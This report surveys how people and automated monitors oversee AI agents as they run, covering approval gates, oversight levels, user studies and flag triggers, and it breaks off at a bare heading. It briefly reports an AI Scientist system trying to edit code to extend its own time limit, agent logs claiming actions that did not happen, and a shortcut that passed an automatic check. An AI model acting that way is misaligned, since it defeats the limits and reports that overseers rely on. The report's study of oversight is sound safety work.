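# Human observers, validators and mediators who flag and pause AI agents as they act

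## How an AI agent acts and where people can step in

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, browsers, databases or payment services. It can send emails, change files or move money, and may take many such actions before anyone looks at the result, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Organisations that use agents therefore often assign people to supervise them. One person watches the agent work, another approves its riskier actions, and someone decides what happens when people disagree about what it should do.

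"Observer", "validator" and "mediator" are plain words for jobs that have no settled names in the field, and each overlaps with several terms in the research literature. People in these jobs rely on two basic acts, flagging and pausing. Flagging signals that an action or a pattern needs attention, but does not by itself stop anything. Pausing halts the agent temporarily and keeps its state so that the work can resume. The effect either act can have depends on when it happens in the agent's work.

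### The agent's cycle

Today's agents typically pair a language model with a layer of ordinary software. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text (the prompt) to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a request to act on an outside system, for example by running a command. The software carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message for the user instead of a tool call. Control returns to the user only at that point, and a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

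The model only requests an action and other software performs it, so a program can hold the request and show it to a person before the action runs. The loop also leaves a trace, a running record of messages, plans, tool calls and results. Traces get long, and when the Codex prompt approaches the limit of what the model can take in at once, the software replaces it with a condensed version. Late in a long run, the model may therefore be working from a summary of its earlier steps.

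The plan can also change as the agent works. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks Claude, Anthropic's model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans to transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense and file it. Then the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap, so it may pause and ask whether to fetch the employer's expense policy before trying again. If the employee agrees, Claude adds what it finds to the plan and continues.

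In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does. They argue that the user hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to do the task, and that it can go wrong in turning the goal into a plan or the plan into actions.

To illustrate the cycle with invented figures, suppose a company's agent has the goal of paying every approved invoice due on a given day. The agent plans an order of work, calls one tool to read an invoice and another to send the money, and reads the bank's reply. If the bank rejects an account number, the agent looks for a newer one in the supplier's file and tries again. Over an eight-hour day it makes 1,000 payments, 10 of them wrong. On average, that is one payment every 28.8 seconds and one wrong payment every 48 minutes.

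Suppose a supplier sends the same $4,200 invoice twice, under different numbers. The agent checks for duplicates by invoice number, finds none and pays both. The bank accepts both payments, and the agent reports no errors because no step in its loop detected the mistake.

### Where a person can enter

People have the most freedom before the run starts. In what Passi and Singh call steering, a user can restrict the agent to certain folders or services, limit its computing time or tool calls, and list the actions that need approval. In Anthropic's products, users can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation.

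Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that much of the supervisor's work has to move to this early point. They imagine a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. If she approves every reply, the agent saves her very little work. If she only reviews overall patterns occasionally, her checks are too coarse to protect, for example, a colleague's unpublished results. They propose that she write down rules, values and when the agent must hand a message over to her, then review what happened and revise the rules.

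Rules cover only what somebody foresaw. A rule to hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier would catch the $4,200 duplicate, but only if someone had thought to write it. Agents also sometimes work around a limit. Passi and Singh recount that when Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system for automating research, some experiments ran past a time limit and the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A limit is safer in software that the agent cannot change.

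People can also step in when the agent presents its plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent acts. Anthropic introduced it because people stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions. Approving a plan is a good way to catch a misread goal, but it would not catch the duplicate invoice, because nothing is wrong with the plan to "pay all approved invoices due today".

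A person can also step in just before a single action, at an approval gate, where the agent must wait for a decision. Here the duplicate payment is at least on the screen, though the approver also needs to see the earlier one.

People can follow an agent as it runs and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes a live to-do list in Claude Code, which users can question or change at any time. Anthropic says it is still looking for the right level of detail, since too little leaves people unable to judge and too much overwhelms them. The agent can also stop to check in with the user. Anthropic reports that Claude does this about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Human involvement during a run therefore depends partly on how well the agent recognises when it should stop.

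People can also audit an agent's work after the run, but checking only the output is a poor way to do it. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method averages each fly's speed and then averages across the group. The agent used one fly to represent the group, and by luck that fly was close to the group average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Reviewing those steps can be slow. In another case that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

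An audit of the payments might well find the duplicate that evening. By then the company is asking for its money back.

### Observer, validator and mediator

The clearest way to tell the roles apart is to ask what each person may do, and what happens if that person does nothing.

An observer watches the agent work and can raise a concern or interrupt it, but the agent does not need the observer's consent for each action and carries on if the observer does nothing. In the payments example, an observer who notices two identical amounts going to one supplier can flag them or pause the agent. If the observer misses them, both payments go through.

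A validator is a person who must approve an action before it takes effect. If the validator does nothing, the second $4,200 stays in the company's account, but so does every correct payment waiting for approval, and some suppliers get their money late. A validator who clicks "approve" without reading lets the duplicate through. That would be tempting for one person who had to approve all 1,000 payments, with 28.8 seconds for each and 99 good ones for every bad one.

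A mediator decides what happens when the agent, its user, its overseers or people affected by it disagree. Suppose the validator rejects the second payment, but the supplier says there were two deliveries and the purchasing manager agrees. The mediator checks the delivery records and decides whether the payment should go through. If the mediator does nothing, a held payment stays held and a completed one stays with the supplier. This default can heavily favour one side, so someone should choose it deliberately.

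One person can fill several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides its mistakes and reports the pattern to others. A finance clerk might likewise approve large payments and only monitor small ones.

### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature classifies human involvement by where a person stands relative to "the loop". *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, briefly defines a human in the loop as someone who approves the system's output, and a human on the loop as someone who monitors it and can intervene. By these definitions, validators are in the loop and observers are on the loop.

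Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the spatial picture misleading and define the terms causally instead. A human is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without that person's contribution, which makes the person a gate. A human is on the loop if the process runs by default but the person can prevent, change or override the result, which makes the person a switch. They illustrate the difference with an older scale of automation, where the computer acts at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 unless the human objects within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more small step, but it reverses the effect of not responding. "Pay when I agree" and "pay unless I object within a minute" look alike on a settings page, but if the clerk is away, only the second setting lets the payment go through.

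In this scheme, a mediator is a gate if the agent waits for the ruling and a switch if the agent keeps working in the meantime.

"Out of the loop" usually means that the system works without people. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses the term for the highest of its four levels of autonomy. But a person who is watching the system can also be out of the loop for one kind of action. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for the driver to correct it, though the driver can adjust the braking's sensitivity beforehand. By the same reasoning, if a supplier payment is instant and irreversible, an observer who first sees it in the trace is out of the loop for that payment.

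Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) offer a more detailed scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ranking agents by the role left to the user. They argue that the level is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still consult its user before each action.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Nearest supervisory role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs the work and calls on the agent for help | Validator of whatever the agent proposes |
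| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Observer with strong powers |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can pause the agent and request changes | Observer, or validator where the agent waits for an answer |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Validator for those actions only |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Observer with minimal powers |

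The observer in the last row, as Feng and colleagues define the role, can only read logs and shut everything down. Many people who watch agents in practice can also ask questions, pause the work or redirect it, which the scale places at levels 2 and 3. At level 4, the user validates only the actions that reach the gate, and the agent takes the rest without asking.

The scale also has no mediator, because it describes the relation between an agent and its user and leaves out third parties such as the supplier. The nearest equivalent in the literature is the escalation Gaube and colleagues describe, in which front-line overseers pass risks they cannot handle to developers or compliance staff. Still, the five levels are catching on as a shared vocabulary. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort a company's own agents by risk, and traces such scales back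 to work on remotely operated undersea vehicles.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish between "control" and "oversight", which are often used interchangeably. Control is operational. It happens before or during a run and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. By these definitions, a validator who refuses an action or an observer who pauses an agent is exercising control, while someone who reviews yesterday's payments is exercising oversight.

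Manheim and Homewood count an automatic alarm that alerts a human as oversight, but they note that it prevents harm only if the human can then exercise some control. A flag on the duplicate invoice, for example, saves the company money only if someone can hold the payment.

Other researchers define oversight differently. Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring and intervening, and explicitly include halting a process while it runs. Baum and Laux reserve the term for people on the loop who are prepared and able to reduce risk, so having to click "approve" is not enough to make someone an overseer. A validator who rejects the $4,200 payment is therefore exercising control in one paper, taking part in oversight in another, and doing something that is not by itself oversight in a third. A company that promises "human oversight" tells people very little unless it also states what the person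 can do and when. The broad sense, which covers both watching and intervening, is more convenient for agents because the same person often does both within a minute.

### What a supervisor needs

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, observation of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The observer of the payments agent has to know that it looks for duplicates by invoice number, because that is its blind spot. The screen has to show supplier and amount side by side, because a column of "payment accepted" messages would hide the problem. The observer needs permission to hold a payment without first finding a manager. All this has to happen within the response window, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point when nobody can prevent the harm.

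Intervention depends on the other three conditions, and Passi and Singh think that builders have the priorities backwards. In the systems they looked at, builders mostly supplied ways to intervene and sometimes ways to control, and gave less attention to knowledge and observation. They suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Their evidence comes from fieldwork and earlier research, and it makes the four conditions plausible but doesn't show how much each one contributes. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues has a similar list, including access to the relevant facts and the causal power to change things, but adds self-control and fitting intentions. That addition seems right, because a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of payments cleared may recognize the duplicate payment, see it on the screen and be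 able to stop it, and still let it go through.

Supervision also has to leave evidence that others can examine. Accountability here requires an actor, someone entitled to an explanation from that actor, a judgement on the explanation, and a consequence. It is visible when others can see who could have intervened, what they knew and did, and who must answer for the result. A complete log alone does not achieve this. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) distinguishes transparency, which lets people see what happened, from accountability, which lets them see why it happened and who is responsible. In the paper's example, an agent orders food that makes an allergic customer seriously ill. The customer may have worded the request badly, the agent may have dropped the allergy from the order, or the restaurant worker may have failed to check it. Nobody can tell which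 without a record of each decision and the reasons for it, so the paper proposes that agents keep a separate record of every exchange with a human. For the duplicate invoice, a bare entry that the validator approved it at 10:42 would not be enough. The finance director would also need to know whether the earlier payment was on the validator's screen and how many other payments were waiting.

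## Observers who watch an agent while it works

An observer sees only the parts of an agent's work that its builders chose to display. Most products show some mix of a plan, a log of actions, the model's explanation of what it is doing, and a view of the browser or file it is working in. The observer has to infer the rest, including why the agent chose a step and whether the step happened as reported.

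### What the screen shows

Magentic-UI, a research interface for agents that operate a web browser, has two panels. One lists the plan, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. The other shows the live browser, which the user can take over, and keeps a series of screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave it to twelve employees of a large technology firm who had never used it.

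One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. A participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and according to the log the agent then added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Other tasks went worse. When the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was there to check each one.

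The reasoning text has a similar weakness. The model generates this apparent explanation of the agent's actions in the same way as everything else it writes, and it can be wrong. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one developer said that the reasoning text was wrong about 10% of the time and that the agent sounded just as confident in those cases. An observer can use the text as a clue, but should check anything important against the files, the browser or the bank.

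Observers can also have far too much to read. Magentic-One, a system of five agents, used 90 messages and 7,230 words on the trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. One agent planned the work and passed messages between the others, which wrote code, ran it, handled files and browsed the web. At 240 words a minute, reading the whole exchange takes half an hour. Passi and Singh add that users often can't tell from such records why the agents picked a tool, relaxed a constraint or treated one agent's answer as final.

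Epperson and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a tool that lets a user pause the agents, step through their messages one at a time, or go back to an earlier message, edit it and run the work again from there. The tool is more useful for locating a problem that a developer already suspects than for noticing one in the first place.

Passi and Singh think builders should show less and choose it more carefully. They argue that many displays start from what is easy to show, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, which won't help anyone see that the agent has kept a made-up fact from one of its tools. Their alternative comes from the fruit-fly laboratory, where an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The agent had to calculate the leg's speed from its position,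 smooth out the noise and label the leg as swinging whenever the speed rose above a cutoff.

The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, checked this with a few plots that a biologist can check at a glance. The first traced the tips of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something went wrong before the labelling began. Another plot showed the leg's speed with the cutoff drawn across it. Ryo also shaded the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless while it is grooming or standing still.

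Using plots to catch an agent's mistakes as it works is a good idea, but there is little evidence for it. The laboratory team examined the results only after its agents had run, so nobody used the plots this way, and nobody compared them with a full log. Plots can also miss errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the curves look fine, but the labels no longer match the movement.

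Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues came closest to testing better displays, trying new designs on two more groups of twelve people. In the first study, people found the most errors with a summary built around the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. When people wrongly accepted an answer, they often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The effect sizes are rough because the groups were small, but a clearer display may make people more confident in wrong answers without helping them catch more errors.

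### How much people watch

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked with agents every day, and thirteen had been programming for seven years or more. The developers wrote instructions, planned with the agent and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. Most never deliberately read its reasoning during a run, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed.

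Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that the developers tended to read the agent's results rather than follow its work because they had cut their projects into small pieces, which the agent finished quickly, and reading the result was easier. The usage figures in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) fit this explanation. The median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts work to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves very little to watch. But the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and waiting to read the result makes much less sense for a run that long.

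Even when they weren't really watching, observers took an unusually long run or a conversation with many turns as a sign that the agent might have strayed from its task. One developer said that after half an hour or an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for.

Stepping in was also of limited use. Another developer found that correcting the agent mid-run didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If every intervention ends in a restart, catching a mistake two minutes into a five-minute run saves only three minutes, which gives developers little reason to watch. This reasoning holds for unreleased code but not for the payments agent, whose mistakes cost money as soon as the bank accepts them, so the developers' habits are a poor guide to how a company should supervise payments.

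Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, who had trouble recruiting elsewhere because of confidentiality agreements. The other five described similar experiences. Most of the 17 worked at well-funded technology firms and had good tools with generous usage limits. The study relies on the developers' own accounts of what they did.

Later studies of other groups suggest the same, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped the agent's reasoning because there was too much of it or it took too long, and one felt that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". In the paper's survey, 25.2% of respondents felt that their attention was limited or had declined over time. Eight of the twelve people who first tried Magentic-UI wanted to leave it running while they did something else. One regular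 AI user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

Developers still want to be able to see what agents are doing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, lists observability among the things agents need before developers will give them more autonomy. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), eleven preferred the agent to check in at milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. People seem to want to be able to check on an agent when they need to, and to know when there is a reason to look. Automated monitors may be able to alert them by raising a flag.

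### What usage records can show

Anthropic runs Claude Code and can follow a session from start to finish, so it could count what users did instead of relying on interviews, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

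Experienced users interrupt the agent more often even though they trust it more, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise it. New users act as validators, approving each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. With experience they become observers, who let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That may well be true, but Anthropic also gives reasons for caution. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change comes from people finding the setting they prefer. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who stay for 750 sessions probably differ from those who give up after ten in ways unrelated to learning to supervise.

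Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% the user wanted to do the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. A correction might well prevent some damage, but many of these interruptions are ordinary teamwork, so the interruption rate isn't a count of accidents avoided.

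A turn that nobody interrupts is even harder to interpret. The record looks the same whether the user read every line and agreed with it or was away. It also doesn't show how many turns needed an interruption. If, hypothetically, ten of every hundred turns contained a serious mistake and users interrupted nine of the hundred, they might have caught nine of the mistakes or none. To find out, somebody would have to review the turns and judge which ones contained serious mistakes.

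Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this fall as good news, and also takes the higher interruption rate among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings are reasonable, but if the rate can move in either direction when things are going well, it means little on its own.

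Anthropic sees even less of the agents that other companies build on its models than of those in its own products. It can examine single tool calls but can't reliably join them into a complete run. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a customer may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

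### What observers overlook

Researchers running an experiment know where the mistakes are, so they can answer questions that the logs leave unanswered. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one "dark pattern", a deceptive design that steers visitors into a choice they might not otherwise make. The 22 participants, who didn't know what the study was about, completed eight tasks by themselves. In the other eight, they supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, as it shopped, posted comments or subscribed to channels.

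Participants supervised recordings of an agent. They could pause the video, let it play on to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. The experiment therefore tests whether people notice a problem, but provides much less evidence about whether they could stop a live agent in time. Participants also didn't have to worry about what would happen to a half-finished purchase.

Supervised runs mostly turned out better than runs by people working alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their results show improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. In the four unchanged tasks, everyone avoided the trick even without supervision. Only about eleven people did each task in each condition, so one person can shift a result by nine percentage points, and one of the two declines is no bigger than that.

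Operator also accounts for some of this success. In an earlier phase, it worked through the same websites unsupervised and avoided eleven of the tricks outright. Supervised runs succeeded at least 90% of the time on those eleven. On the other five, where supervisors did worst, Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation, leaving the decision to a person.

| Trick on the website | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people supervising Operator |
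|---|---|---|
| Trick question: confusing wording beside a checkbox | 45% | 82% |
| Bad default: a harmful option is already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Forced disclosure: the site presses for personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information: important terms look unimportant | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration: an optional account looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it. Many ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This is sensible, since an observer doesn't need to know exactly what is wrong before stepping in. But it works only when the agent does something that looks odd, and an agent may fall for a trick without doing so.

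Tang and colleagues describe the supervisors' attention as tunnelling, meaning that people looked where the agent looked. Four said they had attended only to the product it selected, and two had inspected only the browser tab it opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then later went back to the website and decided they might be too small. Participants reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but it is consistent with what they said in the interviews.

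Operator's layout made matters worse by putting its text on one side and the browser on the other. Eight participants said they kept switching between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less time to watch the page. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked whether that was correct.

People miss a lot even when they can take their time instead of keeping up with a fast recording. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everybody that those checks covered only basic functions, but 43 of the 71 hidden defects remained at the end. In 34 of those 43 cases, the participant rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

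In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond what the task required, so laziness doesn't explain the missed defects. But much of that checking couldn't have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Five times, participants produced evidence of a defect and looked at it but didn't realise what it meant.

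The participants who fixed a defect spent about 62% of their time without touching the keyboard, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix one. They were presumably reading or thinking, so a manager who judges observers by how much they click could easily reward the wrong people.

### Long watches and fading skills

Psychologists studied this kind of work long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double jump. They caught fewer jumps after the first half hour. Researchers now call this decline the vigilance decrement.

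The payments agent makes 10 wrong payments in an eight-hour day. If they occur at random times, there is a slightly better than even chance that the first half hour contains none. The observer's attention may already be slipping when the first one occurs.

Lisanne Bainbridge used the vigilance research in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and the skill needed to take over fades without practice. She also pointed out that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that training.

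Mica Endsley studies situation awareness, or knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with an automated adviser that later failed. Once it failed, people with low awareness were slower to decide. How much of the decision people had kept for themselves made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness mainly to the change from doing the task to passively taking in information.

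Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this older work to agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, with more material arriving than anyone can read. People cope by making quick judgements, such as trusting a plan that looks sensible. The agent also does the work that would have kept their knowledge fresh, so they become worse at spotting its mistakes and rely on it more. Beginners may never acquire that knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless supervision now could make future agents worse, because developers train models partly on human feedback.

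Parts of this argument have direct support. Experienced developers skim, supervisors follow the agent's gaze, and reviewers miss defects while feeling sure of themselves. But these findings describe people at one moment, and none of the agent studies described here followed the same observers for months to see whether they got worse. The claim that observers get worse over time rests on research on older automation, studies of other kinds of AI use, and people's own reports. Samir Passi is also an author of this paper, the developer interviews and the laboratory fieldwork, so these works are less independent than they look.

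The vigilance decrement also needs care when applied to agents. Mackworth's volunteers knew exactly what they were looking for and had almost nothing else to look at, whereas an agent's observer has a large amount of text to read and often doesn't know what form a mistake will take. Attention may fail in both settings, but there is no reason to expect the same half-hour limit. The closest evidence for agents concerns how long people stay alert after a visible failure. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those eleven tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

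The same experiment offers better support for the idea that skill matters. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, but the results suggest that practice at supervising agents may not make up for lost practice at the work itself.

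It is less clear whether people are losing that practice. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which leaves less time for writing code by hand. Twelve of the 21 developers surveyed for *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of their own code. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and said "they looked legit". Bainbridge's next generation of operators may resemble this developer, though one anecdote can't show how common such cases are.

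Mitchell and colleagues want builders and employers to share the work of preventing the decline. Builders should add deliberate pauses at important moments and design screens that help people follow the work or catch up after looking away. Employers should teach observers to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention fades, and make sure they still do some of the work themselves. These proposals are reasonable and have a long history in other industries, but they reduce the benefit of using an agent. For example, a finance clerk who handles fifty invoices a day by hand to stay in practice is doing work the company bought the agent to do.

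Observers may catch more of an agent's mistakes if they learn how their earlier work turned out. Halfway through an experiment with agents, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the outcomes of their first three solutions. Participants had fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before that and fixed 18 of 35 afterwards. They didn't check more often, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better. Familiarity with the tasks may account for some of the gain, and participants' confidence stayed as high as before. Still, a company could easily try this by showing its payments observer, at the end of each day, the wrong payments that got through.

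## Flags and what should trigger them

Observers rarely follow everything an agent does, and flags can direct them to the events they should look at. A log entry records an event whether or not anyone should look at it. For the duplicate invoice, the log entry would be "payment accepted", and the flag would be "the company paid this supplier the same amount an hour earlier". Unlike an approval request or a pause, a flag leaves the agent running.

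Some definitions combine the signal with the response. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses "real-time failure detection" to mean automated monitoring that flags anomalies and then either halts the agent or brings in a person. Separating the two is helpful because a signal too unreliable to stop an agent may still be worth reviewing. Flags also depend on good logs, and a later Partnership on AI report finds that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring.

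### What a useful flag contains

Whoever receives a flag needs to know what the agent did or is about to do, what evidence suggests a problem, what harm could follow, how much time is left, and who should respond. A good flag on a suspected duplicate payment might read: "Second payment of $4,200 to this supplier today. Both invoices cite the same purchase order. The bank releases the money at 11:00. The payments clerk can hold it until then." If the flag read only "anomaly score 0.87", the clerk would have to find all this out before 11:00.

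Evidence is often the hardest part of a flag to supply. *CURA* (2026), which tests alarms for agents that operate a computer, reports that its monitor could detect that a run was going wrong but could not reliably identify why. Such a flag can still help because a person can look for the cause, but it takes longer to deal with.

Better evidence also improves decisions about when to raise a flag. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested three AI models on deciding whether to alert a user to something an agent had done. When the models received organised evidence instead of raw records, they caught more of the cases that deserved an alert in all nine comparisons and raised fewer false alarms in eight. Some results were still poor, with one model's false-alarm rate on one set of cases falling only from 88% to 84%.

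### Comparing triggers

Fixed rules work best where a program can check the facts exactly. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes two such checks for agents doing research tasks. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on 63 good runs. Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in that same set, which would inflate these results, but on 120 new runs the checks still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms.

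Cruder rules do much worse. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) tested a rule that flagged any use of a network tool, and any code run with sensitive data. The rule caught 44.7% of the runs that ended in a violation and wrongly flagged 55.9% of the safe ones. Many tasks involve sending an email, so seeing an agent send one reveals very little about whether the run will end in a violation.

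Amount limits are also fixed rules, but they are based on the size of the possible loss. Vivek Kumkar of Amazon Web Services told the trade publication Senior Executive that companies should enforce limits on steps, budgets and calls to outside services in the software around the agent, because written instructions to the model fail when used alone. A limit caps the damage but doesn't reliably identify which payments are wrong. A $10,000 limit would flag a correct payment of $12,000 and let both $4,200 payments through.

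An agent's own uncertainty is an appealing trigger because the agent can ask before anyone else notices a problem, as Claude did about the hotel charge. It doesn't help when the agent has no sign that anything is wrong, as with the duplicate invoice. Dubey also tested a statistical measure of uncertainty, based on how improbable the model's own word choices were. Removing it from the monitor made almost no difference to how well the monitor detected failures.

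A monitor can also learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them, so nobody has to list the possible faults in advance. Dubey's version caught between 48% and 100% of repetitive loops, depending on the data set. It caught no more than 20% of cases in which the agent had received the wrong document, an error that can leave the agent's behavior quite normal.

What counts as normal also differs between agents. When Dubey set up the monitor on one model and moved it to another, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs. *CURA* reports a milder case, in which the false-alarm rate tripled when a threshold chosen for one agent was applied to runs from a stronger one. A company that upgrades the model behind its payments agent should therefore expect to set its thresholds again.

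A second AI model can judge things that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether the agent is still doing what the user asked. Dubey tested a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model. The judge caught 55% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught every case in which the agent had changed its goal, but only 18% of cases with corrupted data, all of which the pattern monitor caught. Newer judges may well do better. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that a judge can also give different answers about the same run, adding instability to an already unpredictable agent. It proposes turning the agent's actions into a graph and using fixed algorithms to check the graph for signs of trouble.

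Complaints can reveal problems that no designer expected. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used them as the starting point for automated detection in *Wink*. They read hundreds of programming runs that users had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into types. But complaints usually arrive after the harm, and only from people who notice it and want it fixed. A supplier who has received $4,200 twice may take longer to report it than one whose payment never arrives.

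The triggers miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them, though each extra trigger brings its own false alarms. For payments, I would start with exact checks for duplicates and changed bank details, then add a second model for questions that need judgement.

### Counting false alarms

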